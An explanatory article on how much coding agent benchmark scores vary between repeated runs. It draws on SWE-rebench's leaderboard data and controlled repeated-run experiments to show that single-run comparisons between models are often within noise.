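# Run-to-run variance in coding agent scores: what SWE-rebench shows about single-run comparisons

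## How coding agents are scored, and how SWE-rebench runs its tests

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal and a file editor, in a loop to change code. Researchers and companies compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks, each with tests that check whether the agent's change works. The usual score, the resolved rate, is the share of tasks whose tests pass after the agent finishes. Many published scores come from a single run, in which the agent attempts each task once. A second run of the same agent on the same tasks often gives a different score.

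In an early example, *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues ran one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, six times on the same 300 tasks. The worst runs solved 52 tasks (17.33%) and the best solved 56 (18.67%). The totals were close, but the agent solved different tasks in different runs. It solved 98 tasks at least once across the six runs, so even its best run missed 42 of them. Later agents can show a wider spread. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Many papers present gains of two or three points as progress.

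The cloud company Nebius has operated the SWE-rebench leaderboard since 2025. It runs every model five times and publishes a measure of the spread, so readers can compare the gaps between models with the noise. Repeated runs show whether a score would repeat on the same tasks, but not whether it would hold on other tasks.

The task format comes from SWE-bench, an older benchmark that has been public since late 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. Its Lite version, used in the *SWE-agent* case, has 300 tasks and costs less to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers screened. OpenAI released Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a best score of 97% on September 1, 2026, which leaves little room for improvement.

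### From an issue to a pass or a fail

Each task starts from an issue, a report in which a user describes a bug or asks for a change. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, gives an example. A user of scikit-rf, a Python library for radio-frequency engineering, suspected a mistake in a plotting function. The function divides by 1 − y, so it is meant to slightly change any y that equals 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but the code checked x instead.

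The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received the text of the issue and a terminal open in the repository. At each turn the model wrote some reasoning and one command, and the program around it ran the command and returned the output. The agent searched for the function's name, found it at line 4830 of a file with more than 8,500 lines, and replaced x with y in the two faulty lines. It then looked for the project's tests, ran them and submitted its change. A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt. The scaffold is the program around the model, including its prompts, tools, step limits and the loop that runs each turn.

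The agent ended by declaring its solution correct, which has no bearing on the score. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* sets out the scoring procedure in a few lines of code:

1. Collect the agent's patch, meaning its changes to the files.
2. Build a clean container, an isolated copy of the repository as it stood before the fix.
3. Add the tests from the pull request, the developers' own package of changes that closed the issue.
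4. Apply the agent's patch, run the tests and record success or failure.

Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass after it (fail-to-pass), while others already pass and must keep passing (pass-to-pass). In one sample task, from a small library named typedflow, the developers' pull request added a one-line assertion to an existing test, which is the only fail-to-pass test. Before adding a task to the SWE-rebench dataset, Nebius runs the tests with and without the developers' fix to confirm that it turns failures into passes and breaks nothing the tests cover.

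A patch that repairs most of the problem but fails one required test scores zero. The data form a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each task and a column for each run. Averaging one column gives a single-run score, and averaging the whole grid gives the resolved rate that SWE-rebench publishes.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise such a grid, and they can differ widely for the same agent:

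- **pass@1** is the probability that one attempt solves a task, averaged over tasks.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks that it solves in all k attempts.

pass@k was already common in code generation when *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built around settings such as customer service, introduced pass^k. An agent that helps a customer correctly on one try in five has a good pass@5 and is of little use to the shop.

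Suppose an agent makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

with k no larger than m, and each averaged over tasks. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m, and C(c, k) is zero when c is smaller than k. The fraction in the formula for pass@k is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction for pass^k is the share that contain only successes.

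Take three invented tasks with five attempts each. The agent solves task A five times, task B three times and task C once.

| Task | Solved | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

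For task B, five attempts make ten possible pairs. One pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because the success rate is an uncertain estimate. Counting pairs avoids this bias.

At k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/m, the plain success rate. At k = m, the only possible sample is all m runs. SWE-rebench runs each task five times, so its pass@5 is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, while pass^5 is the share solved in all five runs. The agent in the table scores 100% on pass@5, 60% on pass@1 and 33% on pass^5 from the same fifteen results.

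The estimators require attempts to be exchangeable, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) spells out. This means an earlier attempt must leave nothing behind that could change a later one. Starting each attempt in a fresh container helps prevent such carryover.

### Standard deviation and standard error

pass@5 and pass^5 describe how individual tasks behave. For the overall score, the measure of run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the single-run scores. To compute it from n runs, take each run's distance from the mean, square the distances, add them up, divide by n − 1 and take the square root. The standard error of the mean (SEM) is the standard deviation divided by √n.

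In an invented example, five runs on 57 tasks solve 36, 37, 37, 38 and 38 tasks. The mean is 37.2 tasks, or 65.3%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2.8. Dividing by four gives 0.7, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.84 tasks or about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives an SEM of 0.66 points.

The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically falls from the average, and it stays roughly the same however many runs there are. SWE-rebench reports the standard error of the mean (SEM), which measures how precisely the runs together estimate that average. The SEM shrinks as runs are added, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Comparing a single run from elsewhere with the leaderboard requires the standard deviation. Because each SEM comes from five runs, readers can recover the standard deviation by multiplying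 the SEM by √5, or about 2.24. If single-run scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a typical error of about a third of its value.

In the illustration, one task is worth 1.75 percentage points. The best and worst runs differ by two tasks, so they would appear as 66.7% and 63.2% in two separate announcements.

### The design of SWE-rebench

Badertdinov and colleagues built the leaderboard in answer to four faults that they saw in the way teams used SWE-bench.

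One was contamination. SWE-bench tasks have been public for years, so the issues and their fixes may be in a newer model's training data. Nebius collects new tasks from GitHub with an automated pipeline. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all based on issues from 2025. To keep the tasks fairly small, filters admitted only those where the developers' fix touched at most three files and a model rated the difficulty as low or moderate. Nebius compares the date of every issue with each model's release date and flags results that include older tasks. By 2026 the collection had grown to 860 tasks, according to Harbor's *SWE-rebench leaderboard*. Because the process is automated, no person checks every task, and some may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

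Scaffolds were another problem, because a team could raise its SWE-bench score with elaborate prompts, retries or a step that picks the best of several attempts. A score raised this way is a poor measure of the model itself. SWE-rebench runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, a plain loop of reasoning and commands, with the same prompt and a context of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments a model can take in at once). Sampling settings follow the developer's recommendations. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that a model might do better in a scaffold tuned to it. The leaderboard also lists some complete products that use their own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Nebius marks these as reference entries.

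The third complaint concerned self-reported results. When teams run their own evaluations, outsiders cannot easily check whether a "pass@1" came from one attempt per task. The set of tasks may also vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks and that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Nebius runs all SWE-rebench evaluations itself.

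The last problem was the high variance between runs. Nebius runs each model five times on the full benchmark, with different random seeds, and publishes the SEM and pass@5 beside the resolved rate. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, which helps to explain why single runs became the norm. For DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the original paper, one run over the 294 tasks took about seven hours on a cluster of Nvidia H200 chips. Among newer benchmarks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also ran each model five times, and Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass@3 and pass^3 from three trials.

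Badertdinov and colleagues warn against running an agent several times and reporting only the best run. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. With the standard deviation from the illustration, reporting only that run inflates the score by an average of 1.7 points.

Some secondary sites attribute this practice to SWE-rebench. LLM Reference's *SWE-rebench* page says that "the best Pass@1 resolved rate is reported" out of five runs. That is wrong. The paper refers to "mean resolution rates", and a standard error of the mean would make little sense beside a maximum. The February 2026 edition has 57 tasks and a top score of 65.3%. That score can't be the best of five runs, because no single run could produce it: 37 solved tasks give 64.9% and 38 give 66.7%.

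### Changes in the February 2026 edition

SWE-rebench's protocol has not stayed fixed. With the February 2026 edition, SWE-rebench (2026) announced three changes:

- **No demonstrations.** The original prompt included a worked example in which an agent repairs a script that prints prime numbers. Nebius judged that current models no longer need it.
- **No limit of 80 steps.** The context of 128,000 tokens is now the only cap on a model's work.
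- **Interface descriptions for some tasks.** Where the tests call specific functions, the agent now gets their names, signatures and descriptions. Without them, a sound solution could fail because the agent had chosen a different name.

The step limit affected some models more than others. In September 2025 Nebius doubled the limit for GPT-5 in its high-reasoning setting, and the resolved rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. But in the February edition Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model from Alibaba, averaged about 154 turns per task, nearly twice the old limit.

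The tasks also change with each edition, and together these changes can outweigh any difference between models. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 37.9% in the January edition and 58.5% in February. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking went from 43.8% to 57.4%, so the order of the two reversed. The published figures don't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new tasks. Scores from different editions are therefore not directly comparable, and a model's rise from one month to the next is not evidence that it improved. Comparisons within one edition avoid this problem, though with only 57 tasks, each task has a large effect on the score. Nebius has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* article describes a later edition, covering March to part of May 2026, with 110 new tasks.

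## What the leaderboard's repeated runs show

Critics of single-run scores often say that the noise is as large as the differences between models. Badertdinov and colleagues' 2025 paper reports the spread across runs for every model but does not test whether the rankings hold up against it, so any verdict on the claim is an interpretation of the published tables, not a finding by Nebius.

The tables contain enough data for a simple test of whether two agents' average scores differ. The standard error of the gap between the averages is the square root of SEM₁² + SEM₂², and a gap less than about twice that could easily be noise. For a single pair of agents with five runs each, 2.3 is a safer multiple, because five runs give only a rough estimate of each SEM.

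### The first results, from 2025

Badertdinov and colleagues tested models on two sets of issues, one from January 2025 and one from March and April. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in the first set and 105 in the second. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked in opposite order on the two sets. On the January tasks, the newer version, V3-0324, scored 21.7% and the older V3-1226 scored 19.1%, with standard errors of the mean (SEM) of 1.64 and 0.58 percentage points. On the March–April tasks, the newer version scored 21.3% (SEM 0.98) and the older one 21.9% (SEM 1.44). Both gaps are less than twice their standard errors.

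Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a similar comparison because users can turn "thinking" mode on or off. In this mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Comparison | Tasks | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 minus V3-1226 | January | +2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| | March–April | −0.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | +4.5 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off minus on | January | +1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
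| | March–April | +4.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off minus on | January | +1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| | March–April | +2.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Switching thinking off probably helped the Qwen3 models in this scaffold. The non-thinking variant scored higher in all four comparisons, by an average of 2.45 points with a standard error of 0.9. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that the models perform similarly in both modes, with the non-thinking variant slightly ahead in some cases. The January results alone would support that conclusion, but it understates the difference across all four comparisons.

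On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V3-0324 scored 39.7 ± 0.35 and V3-1226 scored 35.2 ± 0.52. That 4.5-point lead would very likely repeat on the same tasks, although Badertdinov and colleagues suspect that contamination has inflated some models' scores there. A larger benchmark also has less run-to-run noise. For the seven models with scores on both Verified and the smaller March–April set, the SEM averages 0.52 points on Verified and 1.00 on the smaller set, although two Llama models have slightly larger SEMs on Verified.

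### The February 2026 table

The 2026 models score far higher, and many have nearly the same score. The February 2026 table, which SWE-rebench last updated on April 19, has 57 tasks and 34 entries with scores. Four of those entries are complete products: Claude Code, Codex, Junie and Cursor. In the extract below, the standard deviation is the SEM multiplied by √5.

| Rank | Entry | Resolved rate (%) | SEM | Standard deviation of one run | pass@5 (%) |
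|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 medium | 64.4 | 1.85 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| 3 | GLM-5 | 62.8 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 70.2 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 75.4 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9 | 1.45 | 3.2 | 73.7 |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 70.2 |
| 20 | Cursor | 58.0 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 68.4 |
| 21 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 57.4 | 2.76 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
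| 31 | Devstral-Small-2 | 38.9 | 2.14 | 4.8 | 63.2 |
| 34 | gpt-oss-120b | 33.3 | 1.13 | 2.5 | 47.4 |

The median standard error of the mean (SEM) over all 34 entries is 1.04 points, so a typical single run has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, or 1.3 tasks. The top 20 entries span 7.3 points, so adjacent entries differ by 0.4 points on average.

Those 20 entries form 190 pairs. With the group's average noise and five runs per entry, twice the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3 points, and 120 pairs differ by no more than that. With one run per entry, it is about 6.75 points, and only five pairs differ by more, all of them between Opus 4.6 and entries near the bottom of the group. Among the leading entries, the claim therefore holds for nearly every single-run comparison and most five-run comparisons.

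The top entry, Opus 4.6, leads the second, GPT-5.2 medium (OpenAI's model in its medium-reasoning setting), by 0.9 points, or about half a task per run. The standard deviation of the difference between one run of each is √(1.48² + 4.14²), or 4.39 points, so the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations. If single-run scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.2 medium would finish ahead in about 42% of single-run comparisons. With five new runs of each model, it would have the higher average about 32% of the time. Both percentages assume that the published averages are the true ones.

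Other gaps in the table are far too large to be noise. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3%, 32 points behind Opus 4.6. That gap is about 11 times the standard deviation of the difference between single runs of two models, so one run of each would be enough to rank them.

Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's smaller model Sonnet 4.6 fall between these extremes, and Opus leads by 4.6 points. Sonnet would come out ahead in about 3% of single-run comparisons based on the two models' own SEMs, or about 9% based on the average noise of the top 20.

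### Where the noise comes from

Suppose that an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt. The outcome of one attempt has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the attempts are independent, the variances add up, and the variance of a single-run score over N tasks is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to the run-to-run variance in the number of tasks solved. A task that it solves half the time adds the most, 0.25. An agent that always solves one half of a benchmark and never solves the other scores exactly 50% in every run. An agent with a 50% chance on each of 57 tasks also averages 50%, but its single-run scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points.

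Models with similar averages can differ in noise because some have more tasks that they solve in only some runs. SWE-rebench has published the number of tasks solved in every one of five runs for three models. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks every time and 40 at least once, so its results varied on only six. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 every time and 42 at least once, so its results varied on 18.

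These counts are enough to predict each model's SEM. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 186 of its 285 attempts. The 34 tasks it always solved account for 170 successes, so the other 16 came from the six varying tasks. Five attempts with c successes give an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) equal to c(5 − c)/20, which is 0.2 for one or four successes and 0.3 for two or three. The site doesn't give the split among the six tasks, but their estimates must add up to between 1.3 and 1.8. The square root of that sum is the standard deviation of a single run, 1.14 to 1.34 tasks, or 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by √5 gives a predicted SEM of 0.89 to 1.05 points.

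| Model | Solved in all five runs | Solved at least once | Solved some of the time | Predicted SEM | Reported SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 40 | 6 | 0.89–1.05 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1.14–1.36 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 | 42 | 18 | 1.49–1.82 | 1.45 |

The predicted SEMs rank the three models in the same order as the reported ones. The reported values are all somewhat lower than predicted, but an SEM estimated from five runs is often that far from its true value.

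The formula also shows why tasks that every model solves reduce a benchmark's effective size, a point Badertdinov made in a 2026 talk about the leaderboard. These tasks add no noise, but they can't separate the models, so the ranking depends on the remaining tasks, some of which give different results from run to run.

A fault that affects many tasks in the same run would break the assumption that attempts are independent. Kimi K2 Thinking may be an example. It solved 41 tasks at least once and 32.7 in an average run. If attempts are independent, the variance implied by five runs is at most the difference between those two numbers, 8.3 squared tasks. The predicted SEM is then at most 2.26, but the reported SEM is 2.76. Chance or a technical problem in one of the runs could explain the excess.

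Badertdinov said that one or two model runs become invalid every month for operational reasons. He gave the example of containers whose clocks had defaulted to the 1970s, which broke date-dependent tests. The team therefore has to decide which failures the model caused and which justify a rerun. The February table also has small irregularities. The pass@5 figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex fit 56 tasks, not 57.

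### Rankings by pass@5 and pass^5

Badertdinov described pass@5 as a measure of a model's potential, and pass^5, which requires success in all five runs, as a measure of reliability. The two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-V3.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 3.5 points on pass@5 but trails it by 17.5 points on pass^5 (42.1% against 59.6%). Its resolved rate is 4.4 points lower than that of Opus 4.6.

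Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest pass@5 in the table, at 75.4%, but is seventh by resolved rate. Opus 4.6, first by resolved rate, shares eighth place on pass@5 with six other entries. According to SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 beats Sonnet 4.6 because it solved tasks more consistently, although both solved 40 at least once.

The most extreme case is Devstral-Small-2, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that ranks lower on the leaderboard. It has a resolved rate of 38.9% but a pass@5 of 63.2%. MiniMax M2.5 has the same pass@5 with a resolved rate of 54.6%. The two might be equally useful to someone who can run an agent five times and recognise a correct result, but on a single run MiniMax M2.5's success rate is nearly 16 points higher.

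Badertdinov and colleagues had seen this pattern in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, Llama-4-Maverick had a lower resolved rate than Llama-3.3-70B (16.0% against 18.1%) but a higher pass@5 (39.2% against 31.6%). They judged Maverick capable of solving harder problems but inconsistent.

SWE-rebench publishes no standard error for pass@5, though pass@5 would also change if Nebius repeated the five runs. An agent that solves a task on 20% of attempts has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs, and one that solves a task on 90% of attempts has only a 59% chance of solving it in all five. A difference of one or two tasks in either pass@5 or the number of tasks solved in all five runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. The ten-task gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in tasks solved in all five runs is much harder to attribute to chance.

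### The site's own commentary

The SWE-rebench team publishes short remarks with each edition, and some of them draw stronger conclusions than the data support. In January 2026 the team wrote that the relatively low SEM of Opus 4.6 "suggests stable performance". But with only five runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, if scores follow a bell curve. The SEM of 0.66 that Opus 4.6 had in February is thus compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.40 to 1.90. The reported SEM of GPT-5.2 medium is almost three times as high, but it still falls inside that range.

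The largest SEM in the table is 5.1 times the smallest, but five runs each would typically produce a ratio of about five even if all 34 entries were equally noisy. Bartlett's test, a standard check for equal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.01 across the whole table, so some real differences in noise probably exist. Still, a single model's low SEM is poor evidence that the model is stable. The February commentary instead relies on all-five counts, which are better evidence because they use the results of individual tasks rather than just five totals.

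The team has also remarked on very small gaps. In December 2025 it noted that Gemini 3 Flash Preview "slightly outperformed" the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by 57.6% to 56.5%. That edition had 48 tasks (SWE-rebench, 2025), so the difference is about half a task per run. If the SEMs were similar to February's, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Google's own SWE-bench Verified results are better support for the team's remark, since they put the two models in the same order.

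In October 2025 the team concluded that extra reasoning did not help GPT-5 solve more tasks, because the medium setting reached a pass@5 of 49.0% and the high setting 47.1%. These percentages are consistent with 25 and 24 solved tasks out of 51, and a difference of one task is too small to show that the high setting is worse. The high setting had also scored lower in September, on different tasks, which is some evidence that it brought no large gain in this scaffold.

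The January 2026 commentary also says that Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5. The gap was 5.9 points, equivalent to almost three of that month's 48 tasks. If the January SEMs were about as large as February's, the gap was roughly twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The lead had disappeared by the February edition.

Claude Code moved even more between the same two editions. AI-Radar (2026) reported that it had the highest score in January, 52.9%. The next three entries, including Opus 4.6 in Nebius' own scaffold, were within 1.9 points, less than one task, so noise could easily have decided the order. In February, Claude Code was 17th with 58.4%, 6.9 points behind Opus 4.6 in Nebius' scaffold, although it used the same model. That gap is about five times its standard error, so noise is not a plausible explanation. The team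 notes that products such as Claude Code may ask a clarifying question or wait for confirmation, which can end an automated run without a patch, but it doesn't report how often this happened. If an agent tends to stop on the same tasks every time, averaging over five runs won't correct for it.

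## What controlled repeated-run experiments found

SWE-rebench runs each model five times, which gives only a rough estimate of how much its score varies between runs. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported a larger experiment, in which they ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They also compared the trajectories token by token to see where two runs of the same agent begin to differ.

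### Ten runs of each agent on 500 tasks

The experiment used three open models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model from Alibaba; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one that the KTH group wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train that model. Each of the six model-scaffold pairs ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. (Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.) Each of the twelve resulting configurations ran ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total.

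The 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points that the group reported are the gaps between the best and worst of the ten runs within each configuration. The standard deviation of single-run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Three of the twelve configurations show the pattern:

| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
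| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 and 32.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 and 25.2 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 and 65.0 |

The gap between the best and worst runs would be wider with more than ten runs. Two runs picked at random usually differ by less than the best and worst do. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two random runs differ by 1.7 points on average, and by at least two points about 35% of the time. A researcher who reran an unchanged agent would therefore see a "gain" of at least two points about one time in six.

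As in the *SWE-agent* experiment, results on individual tasks vary much more than the totals. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its usual temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so in a typical set of five attempts, 37.4% of the tasks had both passes and failures. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so 27.1% of the tasks had mixed results. If attempts are independent, two runs of DeepSWE-preview disagree on about 75 to 100 of the 500 tasks, and two runs of Devstral-2 on about 54 to 72. Most of these differences cancel out in the total. The standard deviations predicted from the same figures are 1.2 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.0 to 1.2 for Devstral-2, close to the measured 1.5 and 1.1.

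Devstral-2 had the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, 24.9 points, in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes this figure as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. For DeepSWE-preview, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points. Scores also fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3 in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a later benchmark that covers coding work other than fixing issues.

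### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A language model writes one token at a time. It first computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and then the software around it picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(zᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one favours the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score. With exact arithmetic, the same input would then produce the same text every time.

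Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests are in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Bjarnason and colleagues cite 2025 work on this by Jiayi Yuan and colleagues and by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab.

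Once two runs differ by one token, their inputs differ too, because the model's earlier output is part of its input for each new token. A different phrase can lead to a different command, which returns different output, and the model bases its next step on that output.

In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first agent had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, causing a Python syntax error. The second found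 the right place and solved the task.

A single pair of runs can't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, since the runs also differed at many later points. An early split usually doesn't change the outcome. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet all five attempts succeeded on nearly half the tasks. A plausible explanation is that many tasks can be solved in several ways, and small differences matter mainly on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

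Runs diverge later at temperature 0. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 at temperature 1.0 to 56 at temperature 0, and for Qwen3-32B it moved from 9 to 32. Even at temperature 0, these positions are very early in trajectories that run to many thousands of tokens.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise. Compared with the recommended temperature, the standard deviation was the same in two of the six model–scaffold pairs and higher in the other four. The increase could be chance. Pooled over all six pairs, the variance was 1.46 times as large at temperature 0, and a ratio that far from 1 would occur about 17% of the time if temperature made no difference.

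Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent, a change far too large to be noise, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same (63.5% and 63.8%). A team that chooses temperature 0 to make its results repeatable may measure a weaker agent and still get results that vary just as much between runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many runs it takes to detect a real gain. Suppose two agents each complete n runs, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true gain of δ reliably, δ must be at least (z_α/2 + z_β) times that standard error. Here z_α/2 comes from the significance threshold and z_β from the power, which is the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Solving for n gives

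n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ² / δ²

For p < 0.05 and 80% power, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.8. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to 9. The table gives the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the experiment.

| True gain (points) | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
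| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known. A team that has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about ten runs instead of nine to detect the 2-point gain, and it can't use the entries that list only one run without earlier data on the noise. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and eleven of the twelve configurations passed a standard test of this assumption. One failure in twelve tests is not unusual.

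Single-run scores on SWE-rebench's February edition typically have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain at 80% power would take 21 runs per model. Five runs per model would be enough only for gaps of about four points or more.

These run counts apply only to a fixed set of tasks. The models were also well below the frontier. Devstral-2 scored about 64%, while the best score that Vals AI lists for SWE-bench Verified is 97%. An agent that averages 97% on 500 tasks can have a standard deviation of at most 0.76 points if its attempts are independent. The median of 1.5 therefore doesn't apply to the strongest agents on this benchmark, though their scores may vary just as much on harder tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that the KTH group's range is not a universal constant and that teams need to measure the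 spread in their own setting.

### Repeated runs on other benchmarks

Later experiments cover other kinds of coding work, some with newer models. They all show that runs with the same setup often give different results, but how much they differ depends heavily on the task and on how the benchmark calculates its score.

Web-Bench consists of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, and every task builds on the ones before it. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, used it to test a system that gives a coding agent feedback after a failed first attempt. They reasoned that this feedback couldn't affect first attempts, so they compared first attempts from runs with and without the system, all at temperature 0. For MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. For GLM-5, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

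Not all of these changes are noise, because an agent that fails a task twice can't attempt the rest of the project. Feedback that helps it pass an early task therefore also lets it make first attempts at later ones. Projects run with the feedback system switched off offer cleaner evidence, and their results varied too. On one of them, fastify, MiniMax M2.7 passed 25% of the tasks on the first attempt in one run and none in the other.

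Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to the environment rather than to the model's choice of words, citing servers that started slowly, commands that timed out and file listings that came back in a different order. These events probably contribute, but they can't always be the only cause, because the two Paginator runs diverged before either agent had issued a command.

An agent's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. Based on these counts, the share of passes in a single run should have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. But the benchmark's overall quality index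 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The index averages the formal checks with five grades from a language model judge, and the grades varied less.

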